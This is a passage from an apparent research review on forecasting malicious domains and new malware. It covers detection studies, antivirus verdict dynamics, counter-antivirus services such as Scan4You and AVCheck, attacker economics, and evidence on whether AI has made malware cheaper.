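Here x is the domain's feature vector and w_k is one set of weights. A domain needs to match only one learned pattern, so the model can handle both spammers who invent new names and those who buy expired ones.

Hao and colleagues tested the system on 12.8 million .com registrations from March to July 2012. They trained the model on 35 days of registrations, skipped a day, and used it to make predictions for the next seven days, then moved the window forward a week and repeated the process. The system detected 70% of the spam domains at a false positive rate of 0.35%, often weeks before the domains appeared on blocklists. They report the same detection and false positive rates for .com and .net combined.

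Hao also compared PREDATOR with two simple rules. One blocks every domain that uses a bad nameserver, and the other blocks every domain that uses a bad registrar. At the same 70% detection rate, the nameserver rule flagged 5.20% of harmless domains and the registrar rule 13.27%, about 15 and 38 times as many as PREDATOR, even though the rules used information about which domains later turned out to be malicious.

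The false positive rate is less certain than it looks, because only about 6% of the domains had labels. Blocklists and the spam trap marked 2% as malicious, and a McAfee service rated 4% as safe in June 2013, about a year after their registration. The other 94% may include unreported abuse and harmless domains that look more like spam than the ones McAfee rated.

If the published rates held for all new domains, 1,600 of 80,000 daily .com registrations would be malicious, and PREDATOR would flag 1,120 of them along with about 274 harmless ones. About one flag in five would be wrong, which is accurate enough to justify investigating a flagged registration but hardly enough to justify refusing it. Co-author Nick Feamster suggests in Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) that a registrar could wait and investigate before completing the registration.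 The labels also identify domains linked to spam, which sometimes delivers malware, so the 70% is not a detection rate for malware domains.

Some registries, the organisations that run top-level domains, have adopted the approach. A presentation by the DNS Abuse Institute (2023) lists machine-learning systems in regular use for .nl, .eu and .uk.

### Newer evidence from registration batches

A simpler method starts from a domain already known to be malicious and looks for others that the same person probably registered. Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson, in *On the Potential of Proactive Domain Blacklisting* (2010), inferred an average of between 3.5 and 15 further domains from each known one. Nearly 73% of the inferred domains eventually appeared on blocklists.

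In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* (2025), Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN studied 16.6 million domain registrations from the first quarter of 2025. ICANN coordinates the domain name system and does not sell a threat feed. The researchers grouped domains with the same registrar and nameservers if each was registered within about five seconds of the one before. They then kept groups of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names also suggested a common origin.

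If one domain in a batch appeared on a blocklist for phishing, malware or controlling infected computers, the rest of the batch was treated as malicious too. Of the 289,000 domains inferred to be malicious this way, 23,000 (8%) later appeared on blocklists during the study.

The fall from 73% to 8% doesn't show that the method has become nine times worse, because Cheadle and colleagues left out spam and used blocklists that don't cover fake online shops, which they found among one registrar's batches. They also followed some domains for only about 60 days, the median delay in the 2026 study, so some had probably not been used yet. A manual check of a sample found no batches wrongly labelled malicious, but the malicious share of the 266,000 is unknown. One registrar's account records confirmed that larger batches usually belong to a single customer, but that customer can be a legitimate business.

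The method also has limited reach, since only 22% of the roughly 2,300 malware domains were in such batches. Its lead time is limited too. The count of 23,000 early warnings assumes instant access to registration data, but ICANN's own data arrive one to seven days late. In one batch of malware domains registered on 2 January 2025, eight of the first ten were on blocklists by 8 January, so a seven-day delay would have eliminated the lead.

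### Which computers will encounter malware

TrendAI forecasts victims rather than attackers' infrastructure. Balduzzi and colleagues trained their system on November and December 2024 data from 12.3 million Windows computers. The 28 features included the kinds of website a user visits, the number of programs installed and the share of activity at night. They counted a computer as infected if the company's own security software found malware on it within 30 days, so they didn't count infections that the software missed.

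The first part of the system calculates odds ratios. Take the computers that later encountered malware, and divide the number that showed some behaviour by the number that didn't. Do the same for the computers that encountered none, then divide the first result by the second. For visits to illegal websites and later discovery of hacking tools, the ratio was 8.51. The system adds up the logarithms of the ratios and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

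```
S = sum of log(odds ratio_j) · behaviour_j
R = 1 / (1 + e^(-S))
```

The second part is a set of decision trees for each kind of malware, and its score is the share of trees that output "malware". The final risk score is the average of the two parts' scores. It isn't a probability, because the formula for R has no term for how rare each kind of malware is. A computer with zeros for every behaviour would get 0.5 from the first part.

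The system also explains its scores, but the explanations need checking. The paper states that visits to file-sharing and business websites put users at risk of coinminers, which secretly use a computer to produce cryptocurrency, but its odds ratios for these visits are 0.56 and 0.58, which mean lower odds of coinminers.

For ransomware, the decision trees had a precision of 92.6% and found 92.4% of cases. But the researchers had built the data with two unaffected computers for every affected one, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.7%. If one computer in 1,000 encountered ransomware in a given month, the trees would correctly flag 924 computers in a million and wrongly flag about 37,000. Only one warning in 41 would be right, compared with more than nine in ten in the researchers' data. The trees' ranking could still help a company decide which computers to patch first.

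It is also unclear how accurate the forecasts remain over time. The researchers tested the trees on data from January 2025 after removing the computers with malware. This test could reveal false alarms but not missed cases, so the detection figures presumably come from the same two months as the training data.

In January 2025 the full system scored 10.7 million computers and gave about 868,000 of them a ransomware score above 60 out of 100. Neither the paper nor the company's later version, *Forecasting Future Outbreaks* (2026), reports how many of these computers later encountered ransomware, or whether computers with low scores did so less often. Flores (2026), one of the researchers, writes in a magazine article that "cyber risk can be forecast", which is probably true to some degree. The obvious way to find out how well is to count these encounters, which the company could do because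 its software records malware on the same computers.

### What an outside check would need

An outside evaluator would first need dated predictions with deadlines, because a forecast that a domain will "eventually" turn malicious can never be proved wrong. To prove when it made its predictions without giving them away, a vendor could publish a hash of each day's list and release the list itself a year later. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the vendor had not changed the list.

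The evaluator would also need every prediction, including the wrong ones and those with no known outcome. A vendor that issues 100,000 predictions a day will always have some striking successes to advertise. The outcomes should come from sources that don't use the vendor's feed, because a blocklist that copies a prediction will appear to confirm it. Attackers can also plant false threat reports, so a single report is weak confirmation.

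Finally, an evaluation needs to compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as an ordinary blocklist on the same dates or a rule that blocks the worst nameservers. For forecasts about computers, the baseline could be a ranking of the computers by number of installed programs.

None of the four vendors appears to have published a check that meets these conditions. TrendAI has come closest by publishing its features, formulas and error rates. Hao's evaluation of PREDATOR kept the predictions in date order and included simple competitors, but it used past data, and most of the domains had no known outcome.

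Even a careful evaluator will find predictions hard to check once customers act on them. If a registrar refuses a suspicious registration, nobody can learn whether the domain would have been used maliciously. The problem is smaller when one company blocks a domain on its own network, because the attacker can still use it against others, who may report it. A company that patches every machine predicted to be at high risk and then sees no ransomware can't tell whether patching prevented an infection or the prediction was wrong.

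A company could give extra protection to a randomly chosen half of its high-risk computers, leave the usual protection on the rest, and compare the two groups. Outcomes in the second group would show whether the forecast was accurate, and the difference between the groups would show whether acting on it helped. For domains, a vendor could withhold a random sample of predictions from its feed and watch what happens to them, although some customers might then fall victim to an attack the vendor had predicted.

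## Measurements of files at their first appearance

Outsiders can rarely check a vendor's predictions, but antivirus companies' products report which files appear on millions of customers' computers, and when. Researchers can use these reports to count how many new files are malicious and to measure how long the malicious ones go unrecognised.

### Files that exist on one computer

In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017), Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files on 100 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec, the maker of Norton Antivirus. They called a file a singleton if its hash appeared on exactly one computer.

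By this measure, about 89% of the program files reported in 2015 were singletons, up from 81% in 2012. Files that later spread also start on one computer, so a detector that must classify files immediately can't distinguish them from true singletons. For such a detector, 94% of files look like singletons.

Malware writers produce singletons through polymorphism and packing. The share of singletons among known malware files rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015. These shares are slightly lower than those for files in general, so rarity alone does not indicate that a file is malicious. The study's labelled collection contained 16 million harmless singletons and 200,000 malicious ones, a ratio of 80 to 1.

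Harmless singletons mostly come from ordinary software. Microsoft's .NET system, the largest source, compiles programs on the user's computer to suit its hardware, and the result is usually unique. Other software embeds a serial number or licence key in its program files, which changes their hashes. An interrupted download also looks like a singleton. A small minority of computers hold most of these files, and more than 94% have fewer than 100 each.

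Li and colleagues also looked at 800 malware families. Of these, 31% spread only as singletons and accounted for over 80% of the malicious singleton files. Another 60% never appeared as singletons.

Their detector exploits the regularities in harmless files. It first uses the other software on a computer to predict whether that computer is likely to hold many harmless singletons. It then compares each file's name, folder and size with groups of known harmless singletons and treats any close match as harmless, applying a looser standard on computers likely to hold many such files. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, labels the rest using their names, folders and close to 1,000 static features, such as the functions they import.

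The complete system detected 92.1% of malicious singletons at a false positive rate of 1.4%. It could do this without unpacking any files because the packers that malware authors favour leave recognisable traces. The test files came from the same collection as the training files, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect later malware.

File names were among the most useful features, but attackers can choose them. In a simulation, an attacker could change 10% of a file's features. The chance of ranking a malicious file above a harmless one fell to 78% for a network that used only names and folders, and to 88% for the classifier that used all the features.

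### How rare malware affects alarms

Symantec's ratio of 80 to 1 makes it possible to calculate how many of a detector's alarms are correct. If the detector catches a share *d* of malicious files and flags a share *f* of harmless ones,

```
share of alarms that are correct = d / (d + 80·f)
```

If 1,000 of 81,000 new files are malicious, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 900 malicious files and flag 800 harmless ones, so only 53% of its alarms would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag 80 harmless files, and 92% of its alarms would be correct.

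| Detection rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 92.1% (Li and colleagues) | 1.4% | 45% |
| 90% | 1% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 99% |

A tenfold cut in false positives raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching nearly all the malware, which hardly changes it. A detector with the rates that Li and colleagues measured would raise about 184,000 correct alarms and 224,000 false ones on the whole labelled collection. A company could send that many files for slower analysis, but it could hardly block them all automatically. The false alarms would probably also fall mostly on the few computers that hold most of the singletons, such as programmers' computers.

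### Block at first sight

Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) reports an even higher share of singletons among malware. About 96% of the malware files that Defender detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. A hash signature made after the first infection protects nobody from these files, because no other computer encounters them.

The 96% is a share of files, and those files may account for a much smaller share of attacks. If 96 of 100 malicious files each reach one computer and the other four each reach 1,000, the 96 files account for only about 2% of the 4,096 encounters.

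Microsoft tries to protect even the first computer with a feature called block at first sight, which delays a suspicious file while the company's servers examine it. Microsoft published the timestamps of one case from 20 April 2017, in which a customer downloaded a new variant of the Spora ransomware disguised as a browser font. The feature worked in five steps:

1. **Local check.** Defender scanned the file on the customer's computer. It didn't recognise the file as malware but found it suspicious.
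2. **Cloud query.** Defender sent a query to Microsoft's servers. Within 312 milliseconds they replied that the file was new to them and suspicious, and asked for a copy.
3. **Hold.** Defender kept the file locked so that it could not run. Microsoft's *Configure cloud block timeout period* gives ten seconds as the default hold, to which an administrator can add up to 50.
4. **Upload.** Defender sent the whole file, which took about two seconds.
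5. **Verdict.** Five seconds later, a classifier on the servers put the probability of malware above 95%, and the servers sent back a signature. Defender removed the file one second after that.

The whole exchange took eight seconds. With a slower connection, the default hold could have expired first, and Defender would have let the ransomware run. A longer hold gives the servers more time but makes users wait for harmless files too.

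According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the feature checks programs, scripts and macros only if they come from the internet. It doesn't work if an administrator has turned off cloud protection or automatic file submission.

Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a faster success. Emotet is a family of malware that steals banking details. At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a new variant reached a customer in North Carolina, and over the next 30 minutes the attackers targeted more than 1,000 others. Microsoft reports that Defender blocked every attempt, including the first.

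A set of 20 decision trees on the customer's computer flagged the file from the instructions it executed in an emulator. At least nine models on Microsoft's servers then flagged it too. Microsoft argues that they are harder to evade than the local models, because attackers can test the local models unnoticed for as long as they like but have to contact Microsoft to test the server models.

An outbreak described as "blocked" may also have been stopped only after the malware reached computers. Microsoft's *Behavior monitoring combined with machine learning* (2018) credits the company's models with pre-emptive protection against a campaign that spread Dofoil, malware that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Corrons, a critic quoted by SecurityWeek, objected that Defender had detected the malware only after it was on the computers. Defender had found a program that had the name of a Windows component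 but was in the wrong folder. Detection at that stage is still useful, but it is a weaker achievement than stopping Emotet before it ran.

Microsoft selected all these cases, which show that the mechanism can work within seconds but not how often it does. Microsoft claims in its documentation to block most new threats at first sight, but neither the Spora post nor the Emotet post gives the share of new malware that got through on the first computer or the number of harmless files that Defender blocked.

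### How verdicts change after first submission

VirusTotal shows many companies' responses to the same new file. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) analysed 235 million files submitted over one year and compared them with reports from a large security vendor's customers. It found that 89% of the files were new and that files reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on customers' computers. Microsoft wrote in its Spora post that new malware takes four hours on average to achieve its goal. If that is right, much malware has done its damage before VirusTotal receives it.

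The first verdicts can also change. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) sampled 14,423 Windows files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They had VirusTotal rescan the files daily for over a year and tracked the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines.

The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. In 68% of these changes, the engine was wavering, typically switching its verdict one day and back the next. Updates to the engines explain about two thirds of all changes. In another 15%, an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive days with the same version and update date, and the researchers found no good explanation.

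About half the files, 7,226, had no detections on the first day. By the end of the study, at least one engine had flagged 81% of these. However, the published counts imply that only between 251 and 442 of the 7,226, or about 3.5% to 6%, ever had detections from two engines on the same day. Most of the later detections were therefore isolated, and many were probably false alarms.

This is why the number of detections required before a researcher labels a file malicious makes such a difference:

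| Detections required | Files whose label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Zhu and colleagues could identify the labelling method of 93 research papers, 50 of which required only one detection to label a file malicious. Joyce and colleagues required five detections for EMBER2024, which is within the stable range, but Kan and colleagues required 40 for Windows files, which is outside it.

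A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with almost identical verdicts, so five detections may represent fewer than five independent results. Some engines also flagged harmless programs only because the researchers had obfuscated them.

Verdicts on Android apps are unstable too. *Maat* (2020) compared scans of the same apps over time and found that almost 85% had at least one changed verdict. *Android Malware Family Labeling*, a study based on industrial practice, reports that family names can change along with the verdicts.

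*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,500 new malware samples for 90 days. The average share of engines that detected a sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed level. The true rise was probably larger, because the daily record began four to eleven days after people had submitted the samples, when engines had already had time to start detecting them.

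The average also hides large differences between families. In a larger collection of 635,000 samples, 72% of engines on average detected each Emotet file, but only 39% detected each file from the sload family. Haq and colleagues found that detection of sload improved over time but remained poor.

Joyce and colleagues' rule of waiting at least 30 days before calling a file harmless fits Haq and colleagues' observation that the average levels off. But verdicts on individual files can keep changing while the average stays level. In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 9% of files had no verdict changes from any engine after day 50.

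### How long unknown exploits circulated

Some attacks remain unknown for much longer than a month. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long zero-day attacks last, which exploit a software flaw before anyone publicly discloses it. They used Symantec's records of about 300 million distinct program files that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008.

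Bilge and Dumitras started with disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software, and found the Symantec signatures for malware that exploited them. They collected the hashes of the files these signatures had detected, then looked up when a customer had first downloaded any of those files. A download before the disclosure date indicated a zero-day attack.

They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. For 15 of the flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why they stayed secret. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 as other criminals adopted the exploits.

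The durations are lower bounds. Two of the attacks first appear in February 2008, the month the records begin, so they may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. Most exploits of those flaws were polymorphic, so the hashes in the detection reports did not match those in the download records. Searching by hash works poorly when most malware files exist on only one computer.

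A learned detector might recognise the program that an exploit installs even if the exploit and the flaw it uses are unknown. The 312 days therefore measure how long attackers could use a flaw before its disclosure, and a good detector could have caught some of the files sooner.

### Malware that nobody detected

Malware that nobody ever detected is missing from the malicious files in all these studies, so a detection rate based on them is a share of the malware that somebody eventually found. Li and colleagues needed strong evidence to label a file malicious. Microsoft's 96% is a share of the files that Defender blocked. Haq and colleagues took their samples from a site where people share known malware, and Bilge and Dumitras needed a signature, even if Symantec wrote it years after the attack.

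Some malware that engines miss can be inferred from its similarity to detected files. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* grouped similar files and found 29,000 groups in which several engines detected most of the members. These groups also contained 190,000 files that no engine detected, which are probably malicious because they resemble the others. But this method cannot find a new family that every engine misses, since no detected file resembles it.

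Even a small share of malicious files mislabelled as harmless could change the results a lot. Suppose that 1% of Symantec's 16 million harmless singletons were malicious. The number of malicious singletons would rise from 200,000 to 360,000, and there would be 44 harmless singletons for each malicious one. If the detector built by Li and colleagues missed all the additional files, its true detection rate would be 51% instead of 92%. The researchers used only labels they were confident in, so the actual error is probably smaller. Estimating it would require analysing a random sample of files with no detections by hand, which is slow when nearly all of them are harmless.

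The missing malware probably also differs from the malware in the records. Criminals who test their files privately before release can discard the versions that antivirus products catch, so these measurements probably cover the most careful authors least.

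## How attackers respond to early detection: court records, market data and economic models

Criminals discard the versions that antivirus products catch because releasing them would lose money. A simple calculation shows when that happens. If a variant costs *c* to make, each infected machine is worth *v* to the author, and the variant reaches *N* machines before detection stops it, then

```
profit = v·N - c
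```

Suppose a variant costs $50 to produce (c) and earns $1 per infected machine (v). It earns a profit of $450 if it reaches 500 machines and loses $40 if it reaches only 10. The malware author breaks even at c/v, or 50 machines, so a detector can make the variant unprofitable without catching the first copy. N has to include every machine that a single detection would have protected, even if the files differ. Most malware files appear on only one computer, but a polymorphic variant can reach thousands of machines with a different file on each.

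The result depends heavily on v. A $100,000 ransom from one infected company covers the cost of 2,000 such variants. Early detection should therefore discourage crimes that earn a dollar per machine much more than it discourages ransomware.

A malware author can respond to early detection by making variants more cheaply. If the cost of a variant, c, falls from $50 to $5, a variant that reaches 10 machines earns $5 instead of losing $40.

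Private testing before release also pays, because the author avoids spending money to distribute variants that would be detected. Suppose each variant costs $50 to make and another $100 to release through spam or hosting, and each machine it reaches earns $1. One variant in five gets past the detectors and reaches 500 machines, while the others reach 10 each. An author who releases five untested variants spends $750 and earns $540, a loss of $210. An author who tests all five and releases only the one that passes spends $350 plus the price of five scans, and earns $500.

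Attacking the detector itself costs more, but it raises N, the number of machines a variant reaches, for many variants at once. If the attack costs $5,000 and lets each later variant reach 500 machines instead of 10, then at $1 per machine it adds $490 in revenue per variant, and the attacker recovers the cost with the eleventh variant.

### What Scan4You sold

Private testing is the best documented of these responses because prosecutors brought one of the largest counter-antivirus services to court. Scan4You opened in 2009 and closed in May 2017. It checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. A single scan cost $0.15, and 100,000 scans a month cost $30. Five single scans would add 75 cents to the $350 cost in the example above, so the price is unlikely to have discouraged anyone. However, customers had to trust the operators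 with unreleased malware.

One Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the Citadel toolkit, so the toolkit's users could test files without visiting the Scan4You website.

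A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who designed and ran Scan4You, in May 2018. Bondars argued on appeal that Scan4You was a legitimate scanner and that he had never dealt directly with its customers. The appeals court rejected this. Diaz (2020), in *United States of America v. Ruslans Bondars*, wrote that anonymity was the service's key feature and pointed to its advertisements on hacking forums. Jurijs Martisevs, who ran Scan4You with Bondars, testified that the two had used it to develop their own malware.

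These records are good evidence that serious criminals paid for private tests, but much weaker evidence of how much the tests helped. The sentencing court found a loss of $20.5 billion, but the press release doesn't explain the figure, and Citadel might have infected millions of computers without Scan4You. Prosecutors also choose their examples from the most damaging customers. The jury convicted Bondars of aiding computer intrusions but acquitted him of aiding wire fraud.

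Scan4You earned little compared with the crimes it supported. Trend Micro estimates its revenue in 2013 at about $15,000 a month, equivalent to 500 monthly subscriptions or 100,000 single scans. It suggests revenue may later have doubled or tripled, although it recorded a decline in Scan4You's checks of web addresses from late 2013 until about April 2016. The operators had to use this income to maintain some 40 antivirus products on separate virtual machines, update them regularly and stop them from reporting to their makers. Trend Micro thinks some services began as internal tools of a criminal gang, which would explain why anyone ran such a business. Rove Digital, an Estonian gang that made money from fake advertising clicks, had a scanner for its own use by 2009.

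### Why a private test is worth more than a visible one

A detector's answers are less useful to an attacker if the detector's owner can see the queries. Suppose an attacker needs 50 queries to get a file past a detector, and the owner has a 5% chance of recognizing each query as a malware test. The probability that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.95^50, or about 8%. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can make any number of attempts without this risk.

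When a detector's owner can see the queries, the owner can also learn from them. Fifty successive drafts of a program show which parts its author keeps and which parts change, which can't be seen from a single finished file. In the theory of signature learning, the defender needed samples that lacked the coincidental strings, and an author's drafts may well include some.

Trend Micro could see some of the tests that Scan4You's customers thought were private. Scan4You's operators usually blocked the reports that antivirus products send their makers about scanned files. But in 2012 they added a check for whether Trend Micro's product already blocked a given web address, and their setup sent every request to Trend Micro's servers.

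Trend Micro's researchers noticed that computers in Latvia were sending queries about certain addresses only minutes before criminals used them to spread malware. They recorded these queries for almost five years. According to the company's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, Scan4You's customers typically checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, so in many cases Trend Micro could block a new malicious domain before anyone used it, though the company doesn't say how many.

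Private tests have a drawback for attackers too, because many antivirus products, including Microsoft's, get part of their verdict from the maker's servers. An attacker who disconnects the product from those servers keeps the file secret but loses that part of the verdict, so a file that passes the test may still be detected on a victim's computer. A company that keeps its strongest models on its servers therefore forces attackers to choose between a secret test and an accurate one. This protection weakens if attackers can use the models' outputs to build a good imitation of them.

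### From Scan4You to AVCheck

After the arrests of Bondars and Martisevs, requests from Scan4You to Trend Micro's servers stopped on 9 May 2017. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online, but VirusCheckMate's traffic stayed flat through May and June. Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using such services.

Two months of web-address checks are weak evidence for that conclusion. Customers who tested only files would not appear in this data, and others could have set up private scanners or waited for a safer service. The authorities had also been arresting the operators of smaller services that resold Scan4You's scans. The British owner of one, Refud.me, received a two-year prison sentence in 2018.

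Services that help malware avoid antivirus detection were still operating in 2025. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains and a server (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). The Hacker News (2025) lists the domains as AvCheck.net, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck as one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The related sites sold crypting, which disguises a malicious file to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise.

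A criminal can use a crypting service to disguise a file, use a testing service to see how many security products detect it, and crypt it again if too many do. Each new variant takes less work to make because the program inside stays the same. Investigators made undercover purchases and concluded that the sites were designed for crime. Court documents also allege that email addresses and other data connect the services to known ransomware groups.

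Neither the American nor the Dutch announcement gives AVCheck's prices or number of customers, so the business cannot be compared with Scan4You's. The Dutch police tried to make customers less willing to trust such services by putting up a fake login page that confronted and warned them. Before the seizure became public, customers had no way to know whether an operator was cooperating with investigators. The formula leaves out the risk that using a testing service will lead to arrest, which matters whatever the service's price.

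In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure. The evidence about AVCheck's users has not been tested at trial, unlike the evidence about Scan4You.

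### Unfinished malware on public services

Some malware authors test their work where defenders can see it. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) found that files from twelve well-known attack campaigns had reached a public sandbox between one and 44 months before anyone disclosed the campaigns, with a median of 13 months. The attackers may have submitted these files themselves, but a victim's security system or a curious analyst could also have done so. Either way, nobody examined the files closely in time.

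To find files that authors themselves had probably submitted, Graziano and colleagues searched everything that the Anubis sandbox had received from 2006 to 2013. They looked for files that an individual had uploaded before the file appeared anywhere else:

| Files remaining after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 32,294,094 |
| Submitted by ordinary users | 6,660,022 |
| Not also part of a bulk submission | 522,699 |
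| Not already known to Symantec | 420,750 |
| Not already known to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Working programs | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

A previously unseen file could still be an automatically generated variant of old malware, so the researchers kept only groups of at least two very similar files, submitted within a week of each other, that showed an author's changes. This gave 5,972 groups, averaging 4.5 files each. A classifier then used the files' code, behaviour and submission details to pick out the groups that looked like work in progress. It identified thousands of cases, including more than a thousand distinct trojans, which are malicious programs that pose as useful ones.

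The researchers defined malware development broadly. They included attack tools, as well as small probes written only to learn how the sandbox worked, so the number of cases overstates the number of malware programs under development. But they also dropped packed files because they could not check them by hand, and careful authors probably pack their files more often than careless ones.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, found that Android malware developers also test their samples on public scanners. They identified 1,623 cases of malware development in 83 countries, involving 13,855 samples. No antivirus product detected 8,833 of these samples, or 64%. The researchers also confirmed 99 submitters as evasive, 45 of whom reduced the number of products detecting their samples to zero.

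Developers who tested their malware on public services took a risk that Scan4You's customers paid to avoid, since public services share files with antivirus companies. Perhaps they didn't know about the sharing, or thought that nobody would notice one upload among millions. The sandbox records suggest that the uploads often did go unnoticed. If the companies had reacted to every test, public services would have been a poor substitute for Scan4You, which charged 15 cents a scan.

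Early submissions can let defenders learn about malware before its release, without forecasting it. But both studies found the malware authors by searching past records. A company acting on such submissions would have to pick them out as they arrived, from among ordinary users' suspicious files.

### Attackers who change as little as possible

Updating a tool isn't always worth the cost. Suppose an old variant still reaches 300 machines, and a new one costing $50 would reach 320. If the attacker earns $1 per machine, updating would lose them $30.

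Exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws, have a large fixed cost. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2017) therefore predicts that mass attackers will keep using an exploit that works and will be slow to adopt exploits for new flaws. Records of attacks on Symantec's customers fitted these predictions.

A criminal can use the same exploit for years and still distribute it with a new file every hour, because developing an exploit can take weeks of skilled work, while repacking a file takes seconds. Features tied to the exploit should therefore remain useful to a detector for longer than features tied to the file's outer form.

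Malware authors also reuse code. Huang and colleagues checked 890 randomly chosen samples from their development cases and found that 138 were new malware and 752 were variants of existing malware. Even most of the people who were actively testing had therefore started from existing code.

Less than 1% of the malware in the EMBER2024 collection, or 6,315 files, initially evaded every product on VirusTotal. That share should be larger if most malware authors tested their files until no product detected them. However, it somewhat understates successful testing, because the collection counts a file as harmless if it stays undetected for a month. Malware authors also need to evade only the products their intended victims use, and an engine on VirusTotal may behave differently from the full product on a computer.

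Other attackers don't need a malicious file. Someone with a stolen password can log in like an employee and use the remote-control and administration programs the company has already installed. A file detector then has no new file to score, however well it predicts variants.

The nearest figure for how common this is comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, weaknesses in identity, such as stolen passwords and badly configured access rights, accounted for 65% of initial access. The figure covers only how attackers got in, and many may have installed malware afterwards. It also doesn't establish that better detectors caused attackers to turn to passwords, which are attractive anyway because they are cheap and give access to many systems at once.

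### Whether AI has made variants cheaper

Language models can write and rewrite code, so they could lower *c*. The largest count of AI-related malware is Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 files with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from computers that its company's software protects. It found 12 (3%), and the software raised alerts on all of them. The rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations, files that security teams had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

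Even among the 12, the role of AI was often small. Eight were builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was written partly with a language model. (Unit 42 gives the number of builds as seven but lists eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.) Another was an installer disguised as a recipe finder, which turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Static detection missed it at first because its digital signature looked legitimate, but behavioural warnings and an analysis on the company's servers then exposed it. Buying or stealing a signature is an old trick, and it seems to have helped this attacker more than AI did.

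Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to create but hasn't helped malware writers get it past defences. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026), published by SecurityWeek, repeats Unit 42's count and adds no new data. To support its conclusion about success, Unit 42 would need to show how many of 405 ordinary malware files from the same sources would have appeared on its customers' computers, which it doesn't do. Most malware files exist on a single computer, so that number could also be very small, and 3% may be normal or even high.

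Another problem is that the data from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, although the report appeared in August 2026. Any of the 405 files created after that period could not have appeared in the data, and Unit 42 gives no creation dates for files outside the FunkSec family. Language models have also become much better at writing code since June 2025.

The way Unit 42 chose its files probably matters even more, because it could include a file only if somebody had already connected it with AI. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, a Help Net Security interview published ahead of a November 2026 conference, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security describes the usual signs in scripts, such as tidy comments on every function and the occasional emoji. Compiling a program removes the comments, so an author who has a model rewrite part of a program and then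 compiles it leaves few traces. Quiet use of AI by competent criminals would therefore be largely absent from the 405 files. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products whose success the report describes, and its customers are better protected than most computer users.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models lower the cost of developing malware. Unit 42 argues that FunkSec's seven builds in six days suggest help from a language model. But a programmer can recompile a program several times in an afternoon, and Graziano and colleagues found groups of four or five similar files within days of each other long before such models existed. In another article, Unit 42 reports gains in efficiency but no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities.

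Kaye's experience partly supports this. At the time of the interview, she had not knowingly analysed malware written entirely by AI in her current job. But in advertising fraud, her speciality, campaigns that used to include tens of apps now include hundreds, because app content has become easy to generate. The apps look mass-produced and share technical features, which should help a detector trained on a few of them recognise others. This is one analyst's impression, and fraudulent apps differ from ransomware, but it is the clearest recent sign of falling costs.

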